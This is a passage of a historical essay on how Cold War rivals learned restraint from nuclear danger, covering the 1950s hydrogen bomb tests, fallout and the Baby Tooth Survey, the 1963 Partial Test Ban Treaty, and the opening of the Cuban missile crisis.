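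The Soviet observers took the tests as a threat. One of them, Simon Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. He told an American scientist that the purpose was "to frighten the Soviets", that they were not afraid, and that Soviet planes could easily bomb American cities. Since the Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb, some of this was bravado. But it suggests that a rival watching a demonstration also learns something about the intentions of the side staging it.

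### A thousand times Hiroshima

The bombs at Bikini, like those of 1945, released energy by splitting heavy atoms such as plutonium. A hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to fuse light atoms, which releases far more energy. Designers can make the explosion bigger by adding fuel, with no obvious upper limit. Yields are given in megatons, or millions of tons of TNT.

| Date | Test | Approximate yield | Multiple of the Hiroshima bomb |
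|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (United States) | 10.4 megatons | 690 |
| 12 August 1953 | Joe-4 (Soviet Union) | 0.4 megatons | 27 |
| 1 March 1954 | Castle Bravo (United States) | 15 megatons | 1,000 |
| 27 March 1954 | Castle Romeo (United States) | 11 megatons | 730 |
| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 (Soviet Union) | 1.6 megatons | 110 |

Castle Bravo was three times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The explosion spread radioactive fallout over thousands of square miles of the Pacific and onto a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon.

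The public knew much less. In August 1953 an American press article, now in the files of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, put Mike at three to five megatons, less than half its real yield. Soviet readers got no figure. The Pravda notice, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Soviet Union Announces Their First H-Bomb Detonation*, stated only that the Soviet test that August had been "of great strength" and that a hydrogen bomb was many times more powerful than an atomic one.

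A few scientists could measure a rival's progress from traces that no spectator would have noticed. After the Soviet test, an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied radioactive material from the explosion and concluded that fusion had supplied no more than 20 per cent of its power, according to the Nuclear Museum. The panel did not consider the device a "true" hydrogen bomb.

### What leaders believed and what they could say

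Dwight Eisenhower heard about the hydrogen bomb in briefings before he became president. In his inaugural address in January 1953, he said that science seemed ready to give humanity "the power to erase human life from this planet". Miller describes him as struggling with the thought of a weapon that might destroy civilisation. That December he warned the United Nations that atomic war would mean annihilation, and proposed a programme he called Atoms for Peace, in which the nuclear powers would give some of their bomb material to an international agency for peaceful use.

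But in October, between those two speeches, he told the National Security Council that "we should use the bomb in Korea if the aggression is renewed", according to Aspects of History's *1953*. China and North Korea had no nuclear weapons. Eisenhower seems to have thought that the United States could still use atomic bombs in a limited war, but that nobody could win a thermonuclear war between the great powers. His public comparison of atomic weapons to bullets in March 1955 is consistent with this view.

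The dates also give some reason to doubt the realist objection that leaders respond only to the balance of forces. Eisenhower gave his inaugural warning seven months before the first Soviet thermonuclear test, when only the United States had exploded such a device. The Soviet Union already had atomic bombs, so the balance mattered to some extent, but he was most alarmed by what his own scientists had built.

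Soviet leaders moved in a similar direction. In a speech on 8 August 1953, Georgy Malenkov, who had become prime minister after Stalin's death, claimed that the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb, four days before its scientists tested one. The British ambassador found some comfort in the speech because, despite its attacks on America, it denied that a third world war was inevitable (Gascoigne, 1953, *Telegram from British Ambassador to the Soviet Union, A. Gascoigne*).

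Malenkov went much further in an election speech on 12 March 1954, a day after news broke that Bravo had forced unplanned evacuations. He said a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization". Time's *The Cold War* reported that this idea was new to Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that such a war would destroy only capitalism.

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and three other leading nuclear scientists were making the same case in secret. They drafted an article that their minister sent to the leadership on 1 April, which Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe in the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994). The scientists wrote that a single bomb could destroy every house within 10 to 15 kilometres, that defence was practically impossible, and that the wind would carry radioactive material around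 the globe. They estimated that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life on Earth impossible. No test could check that figure, because it concerned explosions that had not happened. The minister suggested publishing the article under the names of scientists with no link to the weapons programme, but the leadership blocked it.

The draft mentions two American explosions that month, so the scientists must have finished it after Malenkov spoke. Smirnov and Zubok think that Kurchatov or the minister may have told Malenkov its substance beforehand, but they have no proof. The scientists were frightened, but their fear did not make them trust Washington more. They wrote their article as a rebuttal of Atoms for Peace, which they called an attempt to disorient world opinion. They pointed out that power reactors would also produce plutonium for bombs.

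Malenkov's rivals in the leadership used his speech against him. After criticism at a Central Committee meeting in April 1954, he retreated to the standard line that the Soviet Union would crush any atomic aggressor and that capitalism would collapse, but this did not save him. The Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955) records the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, complaining in January 1955 that even the leader of the Italian communists was now repeating the "gibberish" about the end of civilisation. Molotov also asked why anyone should build socialism if everyone would die in a war, and said it would be better to hand out coffins now.

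On 8 February Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told Soviet legislators that war would bring the end of capitalism and an expansion of Soviet borders. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group of the USSR* (1955) also contains his practical objection that Malenkov's phrase "cannot mobilize but demobilize people". Leaders had reason to worry, because people convinced that war meant extinction might also give in to threats. The charges against Malenkov included his handling of agriculture and his closeness to Beria, the fallen security chief, so his removal is weak evidence of what his colleagues thought about nuclear war.

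Khrushchev's memories contradict what he said that day. According to Nye, he recalled that when he became First Secretary in September 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear power, he could not sleep for several days. He slept again once he was convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons", though he added that the country must still be prepared. If the memory is accurate, he denounced Malenkov in 1955 for saying in public something close to what he already believed. He may have embellished the story later, but within months of Malenkov's fall he was acting as though he believed the weapons could never be used.

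In the House of Commons on 1 March 1955, Winston Churchill said that the atomic bomb, for all its terrors, had not carried people beyond "the scope of human control", whereas the hydrogen bomb had revolutionised "the entire foundation of human affairs". He hoped that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". He made the speech to defend the British decision to build a hydrogen bomb. He thought a war fought with such weapons would be a catastrophe for everyone, and he saw that as a reason for Britain to have them.

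Leaders' private beliefs and public statements came closer together at the Geneva summit of July 1955. Eisenhower talked with the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, whom he knew from the Second World War, with only an interpreter present. He said that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded in a month and conditions helped the dust spread. Zhukov replied that he personally favoured abolishing such weapons, and asked him to imagine what a few hundred bombs from each side would do to the atmosphere. Khrushchev said years later that Geneva had convinced the Soviet leaders that their enemies "were afraid of us in the same way as we were of them". In 1956 his party dropped its doctrine that a new world war was inevitable.

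### Separate lessons and the sentence of 1985

This is Nye's clearest case of concurrence of beliefs. He cites Churchill and Khrushchev as evidence that the two blocs learned the lesson independently, and the record of 1953 to 1955 largely supports him. Eisenhower's and Kurchatov's warnings were not based on any treaty, joint study or exchange of data.

The Soviet scientists' conclusion was only partly independent. Kurchatov and his colleagues did their own calculations, but they drew on evidence from the American tests and on the alarm about them abroad. Eisenhower and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had also spoken publicly about the danger in late March 1954, just before the article reached the Soviet leadership. The physics was the same in both countries, which made agreement easier.

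The two governments first put the conclusion in a shared text thirty years later. In November 1985, again in Geneva, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and that neither side would seek military superiority. Reagan had been using the sentence in speeches since 1982.

The long public silence made it harder for Americans to judge how much Moscow feared nuclear war. A press clipping also on file at the NSA quotes Malenkov's warning, but introduces him as a man who recognised the power of the hydrogen bomb and opposed its effective control. Once he had taken the warning back, anyone in Washington who judged the Soviet leadership by its official line would have thought that it expected to win a nuclear war. Doubts persisted into the 1970s. In 1976 Paul Nitze and other American hawks were alarmed that their country was weak in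 nuclear arms, though it had tens of thousands of weapons, and in 1979 Henry Kissinger predicted that Soviet risk-taking "must exponentially increase". As Nye observes, the opposite happened. Both governments had long been afraid of nuclear war, but influential Americans were still unsure how far Moscow's fear would restrain it. A joint statement could make the fear on both sides common knowledge.

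### Arsenals and war plans

Both countries kept building nuclear weapons, which raises the question of how much their leaders had learned. The Soviet Union carried out three nuclear tests before Stalin's death and sixteen between August 1953 and the end of 1955, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Hydrogen Bomb*. The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and some 20,000 when Eisenhower left office in 1961. In 1960 he ordered a single plan for nuclear war, and the Strategic Air Command produced one for a strike of 2,164 megatons, or about 144 Castle Bravos. The strike would have hit China as well as the Soviet Union, because the planners treated the two as one bloc.

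Strategists in both countries also kept looking for ways to gain an advantage. American experts planned how to destroy enemy forces before they could be used and how to climb a "ladder" of escalation. In secret military articles that a spy passed to the CIA in 1961 and 1962, Soviet generals argued that they needed many long-range missiles to strike the enemy's nuclear forces.

Some of this is compatible with the belief that nobody could win. A weapon that a government could never use would not deter anyone, so leaders who wanted only to prevent war still had to make its use seem possible. Nye calls this the "usability paradox", and Khrushchev's remark about being prepared expresses the same thought. But while deterrence requires some weapons that will survive an attack, it is hard to see why it would require 20,000, or why a strike meant to punish Moscow had to include China.

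Nye's point that different parts of a government learn different lessons at different speeds explains more of the record. Eisenhower, Malenkov and Zhukov doubted that a thermonuclear war could serve any purpose, while the organisations beneath them went on planning to fight one. Leaders became very reluctant to start a war between the superpowers, but they did not see this as a reason to stop adding weapons, because each side expected the other to continue. In terms of the earlier game, both sides faced a greater danger without having gained the trust that joint restraint requires.

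### Seeing an explosion and knowing its size

Most of the leaders who changed their minds had not watched a hydrogen bomb explode. Eisenhower learned from briefings, Khrushchev from "all the facts" he was given on taking office, and Churchill from reports of a weapon his country did not yet have. Kurchatov's group based its argument on yields, the radius of destruction and estimates of fallout.

Seeing an explosion did matter to some people. Zhukov told Eisenhower that he had seen how lethal the weapon was. In September 1954 he had supervised an exercise in the southern Urals in which 44,000 soldiers staged a mock battle after an aircraft dropped a 20-kiloton bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, identified the November 1955 test as a turning point on his way to becoming a dissident. Laurence, who in 1946 had lamented the public's complacency, saw a hydrogen bomb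 explode in 1956 and wrote that he was "awestruck", according to the magazine Undark.

But watching a smaller test could also reassure people. An American soldier who attended the atomic tests in Nevada wrote, in an article on the teaching site History Matters, that a little basic information would do the public more good than the "fear-producing technical talk" he had heard beforehand. Many reporters at Bikini had reacted similarly. Spectators' conclusions depended on what they had expected, how far away they stood and whether they knew about the radiation; Zhukov and Sakharov already had the figures when they watched.

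The public had few figures on the hydrogen bomb until the Bravo test. At the end of March 1954, with protests growing abroad, reporters questioned Eisenhower and Strauss about the tests. From their answers, ordinary Americans learned that one hydrogen bomb could destroy an entire metropolitan area.

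## Fallout and the test ban, 1954–1963

At the same press conference at the end of March 1954, Strauss spoke about the people whom the Bravo test had contaminated. He said that the 236 Marshall Islanders whom American forces had evacuated appeared to him "well and happy". He wrongly said that the boat of 23 Japanese fishermen with burns must have been well inside the danger area, and that chemicals in the coral dust, rather than radioactivity, had probably burned them.

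Fallout is the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and which later settles, sometimes thousands of kilometres away. It resembles the dangers of AI more closely than any other danger of the nuclear age does. People could not see it once it had spread, experts disputed how much harm it did, and it hurt some people far more than others. Yet in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. If fallout led them to sign, rivals can learn some restraint from an obscure danger, and the strong reading of the case against learning is false. But other things also pushed the three governments to sign.

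### The Lucky Dragon and the islanders

On 1 March 1954 the tuna boat Lucky Dragon was about 80 miles east of Bikini, outside the danger zone that the Americans had declared for their nuclear test. A few hours after the explosion, white ash began to fall on the deck. The crew did not know that it was coral from the reef, which the explosion had pulverised and made radioactive. When they reached port two weeks later, they had burns and other symptoms of radiation sickness. Later estimates put their doses at between 1.7 and 6 gray, enough in the worst cases to kill without treatment. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from his blood transfusions.

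Ash also fell on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles from Bikini, where children played in it. American forces evacuated the islanders about two days later, after they had absorbed roughly 1.75 gray of radiation. Most of the children under ten later developed growths in the thyroid, which collects radioactive iodine. The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations, so the islanders petitioned the UN in April 1954 to stop the tests. The UN's Trusteeship Council allowed the tests to continue but asked for better precautions.

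People also lived downwind of the test sites in Nevada and Soviet Kazakhstan. *Nuclear Bodies*, a book about such communities, argues that science and politics made their injuries invisible. Researchers based their risk models on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who had absorbed radiation from outside the body. The models left out radioactive material that people downwind swallowed or breathed in, although this kind of exposure became far more common.

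The fullest account of what followed is the historian Toshihiro Higuchi's *Political Fallout* (2020). He finds that until 1953 the American, British and Soviet governments all defined the danger to the public as acute illness near the test site. They were already secretly tracking fallout around the world for military purposes, because they could learn about their rivals' bombs from the debris. They therefore had some of the evidence of a global danger well before the public did.

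In Japan, an attempt to reassure shoppers made the contamination visible. The authorities checked tuna against the strictest available standard to show that it was safe, but they found more contaminated fish, and a national panic followed. Housewives led a campaign against nuclear tests that collected some 30 million signatures by the summer of 1955. American and Japanese officials then asked their scientists to calm people by explaining the idea of a permissible dose.

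### How strontium-90 reaches children's bones

The crew and the islanders were close enough to fall ill within days. Almost everyone else received only a tiny dose, and slowly, because a hydrogen bomb pushes much of its debris into the stratosphere, and rain and snow bring it down over the following months and years. Scientists worried most about strontium-90, which takes 28 years to lose half its radioactivity.

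The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for parents in St. Louis, explained how radioactive strontium from fallout reaches children. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so plants absorb both from the soil, and cows that eat the plants pass both into their milk. Children who drink the milk build the strontium into their bones and teeth, where it keeps giving off radiation.

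Infants are more exposed than adults because they live largely on milk, although milk carries less strontium for each gram of calcium than cereals do. The Finnish dental researcher Inkeri Rytomaa, in *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963*, adds that babies are less able to keep strontium out of their bones than at any later age. In a later paper Rytomaa notes that a cow's body screens out about 95 per cent of the strontium in its fodder.

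Scientists measured contamination in strontium units, or picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, so they could compare samples from a Chicago dairy, a Helsinki tooth and a human bone. For a time people called the measure the sunshine unit, after Project Sunshine, a secret study of the contamination by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested the American bombs.

### The dispute over low doses

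Doctors knew that burns and radiation sickness occur only above a threshold dose, but geneticists had reason to think that even the smallest dose could cause inherited damage. Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments suggested that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose. *Thresholds of uncertainty* (Jolly 2004) places two questions at the centre of the fallout controversy: whether small doses did any significant harm, and how a responsible scientist ought to behave in a public dispute.

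The first question mattered because small doses reached so many people. In February 1955 the AEC put the average American's exposure from all tests so far at about a tenth of a roentgen, roughly what a chest X-ray gave at the time. For this purpose that is about a tenth of a rad, a rad being a hundredth of a gray. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis estimated, mainly from atomic bomb survivors, radiologists and patients treated with X-rays, that each rad causes about two extra cases of leukaemia a year in every million people. Combining the two figures gives:

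- for one person, 0.1 × 2 in a million, or one chance in five million each year
- for 165 million Americans, about 33 extra cases a year
- for 2.8 billion people, if everyone in the world had the same dose, about 560 extra cases a year

If there is a threshold anywhere above a tenth of a rad, all three figures fall to zero. Nobody could tell whether the true figure was 33 or zero by counting patients, because leukaemia killed roughly 10,000 Americans a year and chance alone would change that total by about 100 from one year to the next.

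Defenders of the tests emphasised the small risk to each person, while critics emphasised the total number of victims, even when both accepted the same arithmetic. The physicist Edward Teller and his colleague Albert Latter compared the risk from worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight. Sakharov estimated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually harm about 10,000 people, most of them not yet born. Critics also objected that these people had not agreed to take the risk, whereas an overweight person has some choice. Measurement could not settle whether one country's security justified harming bystanders in another.

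The AEC began with a large advantage because it held most of the monitoring data. It could stress what scientists knew, compare fallout with natural radiation and leave its critics to prove harm. But it both promoted the tests and judged their safety, and people trusted it less as they noticed this.

In June 1956 two panels of eminent scientists, one from the US National Academy of Sciences and one from Britain's Medical Research Council, published their assessments. The American geneticists accepted that any dose to the reproductive organs adds mutations, but judged that fallout had so far contributed much less than medical X-rays. The British were similarly reassuring about genetic damage. But Higuchi shows that the panels strongly disagreed about strontium-90 and cancer. The Americans saw no reason to object to 100 strontium units in everybody's bones, while the British would have wanted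 an immediate review if the level rose far above 10. Neither panel had observed illness at such levels, so they were disagreeing about how wide a safety margin to leave for what they didn't know.

Supporters of arms control in both countries took the disagreement as a reason to suspend tests until scientists knew more. Adlai Stevenson, that year's Democratic presidential candidate, had already called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. Opponents of a ban borrowed the language of pollution control and promised a "clean bomb" that would produce little fallout.

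Scientists with government jobs were in an awkward position. *Scientists, the Public, the State, and the Debate* (Laucht, 2015) describes Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association, several of whose members had worked for the state. The association tried to maintain "objectivity" in political matters, but any statement about strontium had political consequences. Its April 1957 statement on strontium made some of its senior members and their colleagues in the atomic establishment uneasy.

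In May 1957, after a speech at Washington University in St. Louis, the American chemist Linus Pauling drafted an appeal with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. They wrote that every added amount of radiation damages human health and called for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. In January 1958 Pauling gave the UN the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. They showed that the worry was widespread among scientists, but they could not settle whether radiation is harmless below some threshold dose, and many signatories did not work on radiation. Pauling's opponents treated the petition as a political act, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded to know who had helped him collect the signatures.

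### A committee with scientists from both blocs

The UN had set up its own scientific committee in December 1955, with members from fifteen countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and India. Scientists had proposed a UN study, hoping it would lead to regulation of the tests. The American and British governments backed a committee with a purely technical task because they wanted to keep fallout separate from talk of a ban.

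According to Higuchi, Western members used their superior research resources to steer the committee towards a reassuring conclusion, but gradually lost control of it. They had persuaded the committee to concentrate on milk. Japanese scientists then examined their own country's diet and found that brown rice was much more contaminated. A survey of milk alone would have underestimated the danger to much of Asia.

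The Soviet members had mixed motives. Their government was campaigning for a ban and welcomed evidence that American tests were harmful. Soviet geneticists were also defending their science against the followers of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics and had the support of Stalin and then Khrushchev. They did so by stressing the genetic danger of fallout, and physicists joined them. Because propaganda and honest alarm were both reasons to stress the danger, it is hard to tell from Soviet statements alone how worried Moscow was.

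In its 1958 report, the committee concluded that even the smallest doses might cause genetic damage and perhaps other harm. It calculated leukaemia cases both with and without a threshold dose for harm, and declined to endorse a Soviet call to end the tests. Scientists from both blocs had nevertheless produced a common account of where the strontium was, how it got there and what was still unknown. Each government now knew that the other's experts had seen the same figures.

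### The Baby Tooth Survey

The biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal Nature in August 1958 that scientists collect milk teeth from around the world. The crown of a milk tooth forms mostly in the first year of life and then barely changes, so it keeps a record of the strontium in the child's diet at that time. A child born in 1951 would lose the first teeth around 1957 or 1958, so scientists could use them to measure what babies had absorbed when nobody was testing them. Teeth were also much easier to obtain than bones.

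The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, took up the idea that December. Missouri Encyclopedia reports that a government study had suggested the city was a "hot spot" for fallout. Many members opposed the tests, but the committee never took an official position on them, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*. The US Public Health Service gave the university's dental school $197,454 for the laboratory work. This funding suggests that officials outside the AEC also wanted independent figures.

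The physician Louise Reiss directed the collection, and most of the volunteer organisers were women. They distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, and children's television programmes asked viewers to send in their teeth. Donors received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The survey gathered almost 15,000 teeth in its first year and about 300,000 by 1970. Reiss's *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (1961), published in *Science*, covered 20,439 teeth and concluded that teeth accurately reflect the strontium in bone.

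One tooth contained too little strontium to measure reliably, so the laboratory pooled teeth of the same type from children born at about the same time. It also separated bottle-fed children from breast-fed ones, who had about a quarter less strontium. Harold Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* (1972), set out how the laboratory related teeth to milk. The level in a tooth crown is a fixed fraction, K, of the level in local milk, and he calculated K by adding up what the child gets before and after birth:

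K = (share of crown formed before birth × 1.6 × 0.18) + (share formed after birth × 0.8)

The 1.6 allows for the strontium that a pregnant woman gets from foods other than milk, and 0.18 is the fraction of her intake that reaches the fetus. The 0.8 is the fraction that passes from a bottle-fed baby's milk into the tooth. A baby's front tooth is 32 per cent complete at birth, which gives 0.09 + 0.54, or about 0.63. A second molar is only 5 per cent complete at birth, which gives about 0.77. Both figures match the values Rosenthal reports for the teeth, though the agreement is a little less impressive than it looks because he chose 0.8 as a compromise between uncertain estimates. The most important result is that strontium in the teeth varied linearly with strontium in the milk, both while fallout was increasing and while it was decreasing.

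The levels rose quickly, in St. Louis and in Helsinki, where Rytomaa analysed 2,662 teeth:

| Year of birth | St. Louis (strontium units) | Helsinki (strontium units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 0.18 | – |
| 1956 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1957 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 1958 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 1963 | 10.6 | 6.8 |

The St. Louis figures from 1956 on are for incisors, and the last figure is a peak for children born in late 1963 and early 1964. The figure for second molars reached 14.6.

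Popular accounts turn these results into multiples that do not agree. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health gives a more than 30-fold rise between births in 1947 and 1958, UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* gives a 50-fold rise between 1950 and 1963, and Washington University in St. Louis gives a 100-fold rise between 1945 and 1965. They compare different years, and all start from levels so close to zero that a tiny change in the starting figure greatly changes the multiple. The absolute levels are more useful. By the standards of 1956, the peak in the St. Louis teeth was about a seventh of what the American panel would have tolerated in bone, but above the level at which the British panel began to be concerned. Teeth and bone are not quite the same, but the comparison shows why good measurements did not end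 the argument.

The survey also measured only exposure and did not follow the donors to see who fell ill. Nine years after the treaty, Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects of such levels were still unknown. By the early 1960s scientists could confidently identify the source of the strontium, because it does not occur in nature in significant amounts, and measure how much was in a child's teeth, but they could not say how many children it would kill.

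### Surveys in other places

Researchers also copied the method in Canada, Germany, Japan and other American cities. A Danish survey, Aarkrog's *Strontium-90 in shed deciduous teeth collected in Denmark, the Faraoes and Greenland* (1968), analysed about 10,000 teeth from 25 schools. The Swiss government ran a programme too, and *Plutonium from Above-Ground Nuclear Tests in Milk Teeth* reports that it included children born as early as 1950 and continued for decades.

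The surveys found large differences between places. Children in California had about half as much strontium in their teeth as children in St. Louis. Italian children born in 1959 and 1960 had two and a half times as much as those in Helsinki. A global average would have hidden these differences and the much larger one between all these children and the people of Rongelap. But most of the foreign tooth studies came out too late to influence the treaty, and the Danish researchers were still collecting teeth in 1965.

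Other local surveys came earlier and had more political effect. During the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, scientists and citizens in places such as Minnesota and Wales measured radioactivity in their own food because they resented government control of the data. Higuchi writes that they found unusually contaminated wheat and milk and forced officials to admit that their assurances rested on inadequate science.

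### From a pause to a treaty

The Soviet Union finished a series of tests and announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing. The Americans and the British finished theirs and joined the pause that autumn, when the three governments opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. They soon disagreed about how to detect cheating. Aircraft could collect debris from an atmospheric test far outside the country that carried it out. But an underground test left little or no debris abroad, and a small one could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying.

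In April 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban only atmospheric tests, which would need no inspectors. Khrushchev refused. In September 1961 the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing in the atmosphere, though Sakharov had urged Khrushchev not to, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb in history, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962. That August, Washington and London proposed two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other exempting underground ones, and Khrushchev rejected both. By the following winter the two sides were bargaining over the number of inspections, with Moscow offering two or three a year and Washington asking for seven or more.

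Khrushchev dropped the demand for a complete ban on 2 July 1963, three weeks after a conciliatory speech by Kennedy. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the treaty in ten days. It took effect in October.

### Why they signed

Higuchi argues that the test ban was first proposed to check the arms race, and that fallout gave it a second purpose, to stop radioactive pollution. He uses the term "politics of risk" for the long struggle over the science, acceptability and policy consequences of fallout. In his account, people in many countries came to regard the contamination as unacceptable while experts still disagreed about the harm, and no scientific discovery settled the matter.

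The wording of the treaty supports him. Its preamble states the wish to end "the contamination of man's environment", and its first article bans any underground explosion that spreads debris beyond the testing country's borders. A government concerned only with slowing weapons development would have had no reason to care where the debris went. One concerned only with detecting cheating might have cared, but it would also have wanted to ban large underground tests, which the treaty allowed even though seismographs could already detect them from abroad.

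Kennedy took the critics' side of the old argument about the number of fallout victims when he presented the test ban treaty on television on 26 July 1963. He said that the children who would get cancer or leukaemia might seem few compared with the victims of natural hazards, but that this was "not a statistical issue". He was trying to win public support, so the speech is better evidence of what he thought would persuade Americans than of his own motives.

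The events of 1961 and 1962 count against Higuchi's argument. Both governments knew far more about fallout than they had in 1954, yet they put more of it into the air than ever. Higuchi replies that some leaders and advisers still found fallout morally objectionable even as they approved the tests. That is plausible, but each government evidently put testing ahead of concerns about fallout whenever it thought it needed the tests.

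Underground testing helps to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to stop testing in the atmosphere. The United States carried out its first fully contained underground test in September 1957. American opponents of arms control developed the technique so that tests could continue without fallout, and Soviet scientists later worked out their own. Once both countries could test underground, they gave up much less by ending atmospheric tests. In terms of the earlier game, a government also had less to gain by cheating. Its rival would soon detect the debris, the same fallout that got into children's teeth, so each side could check on the other without inspectors or much trust.

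The treaty was a weak arms control measure. It could make it harder for countries without the bomb to develop one, and Kennedy worried a great deal about China doing so. But his generals accepted the treaty only on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. A realist would add that each superpower had just finished a large series of atmospheric tests and had less to gain from another.

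Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the most familiar explanation for the treaty, fits its timing but does not explain its design. The treaty followed within ten months, but the Americans had proposed an atmospheric ban three years before the crisis and had presented a draft treaty two months before it. The crisis may have helped to persuade Khrushchev to accept what he had previously refused, but by then he was also quarrelling openly with China and had reason to want better relations with Washington. These motives are hard to separate.

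The Baby Tooth Survey is more likely to have helped with ratification of the test ban treaty, and with the general alarm about milk, than with the decision to negotiate. Its supporters often overstate its influence. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, it probably contributed to Eisenhower's halt to testing, but that pause began weeks before the survey did, and the laboratory did not open until 1961. The famous 50-fold rise cannot have persuaded Kennedy either, because children born in 1963 were still years away from losing their teeth. The survey did produce earlier results, and *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that Louise Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented them to the Senate in support of the treaty in 1963.

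Fallout seems to have been necessary for this treaty but far from sufficient. Without it, the two governments would have had little reason to distinguish tests that release dust abroad from tests that do not. They would also probably have kept polluting the air if they had not been able to test underground.

### What the treaty did not stop

The United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to Knox's *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* (2025). By the Harvard school's count, 215 were in the atmosphere. Nearly all the others were underground, and some of those leaked. France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Rosenthal found that strontium in St. Louis milk fell more slowly after 1967 and concluded that new material was still reaching the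 environment. French and Chinese tests are an obvious source, though he was also worried about nuclear reactors.

The arms race did not slow down either. New Books Network's "Toshihiro Higuchi, *Political Fallout*" describes a faster build-up after the treaty. Alvarez and Mangano (2022), who campaign on the health effects of radiation, value the treaty as an early global environmental agreement but agree that it did not slow the arms race. Most of what the superpowers learned from fallout was simple learning in Nye's sense, because they found a cleaner way to pursue the same aim. Higuchi suggests that the treaty even made the arms race easier to tolerate by moving its harms out of public view.

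Governments that had never signed the 1963 treaty, or had signed it without having a bomb to test, also came to see atmospheric testing as unacceptable. International pressure eventually brought France and China to stop, and no country that has declared itself a nuclear power since China did has tested in the atmosphere. A full test ban, opened for signature in 1996, has still not come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

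The treaty did nothing for the people whom fallout had already injured. American officials had let the people of Rongelap go home in 1957 and told them the atoll was safe. In 1985 the islanders, who no longer believed this, left again on a Greenpeace ship.

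## The Cuban missile crisis and the different lessons drawn from it

During the Cuban missile crisis, nine months before negotiators finished the test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Fallout had alarmed people over years, through measurements of fish, milk and bone. The crisis frightened both governments at once and within days, so it is a good test of how much two rivals can learn from a sudden danger.

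In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to install nuclear missiles secretly in Cuba, partly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and partly to make up for the American lead in long-range missiles. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites and then invade, but on 22 October he announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade was legally an act of war. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey, where they were within range of the Soviet Union.

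### What each leader knew and feared

Kennedy knew where most of the missiles were and that his own forces were far stronger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* estimates that at the peak of the crisis the United States had about 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use, against perhaps 300 to 500 on the Soviet side. This advantage did not reassure him, since a few warheads could destroy several American cities. He could not tell whether any warheads had reached Cuba and had to assume that they had. He also feared that attacking the island would provoke a Soviet move against West Berlin, which NATO could hardly defend without nuclear weapons. His aide Theodore Sorensen wrote that Kennedy later put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even".

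Khrushchev had expected to get away with placing missiles in Cuba. In July he assured Che Guevara, one of Castro's ministers, that there would be "no big reaction from the US side", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 27 October he had reason to think that he was losing control of events. Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down the U-2 without asking Moscow, and Castro had written to him urging a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded.

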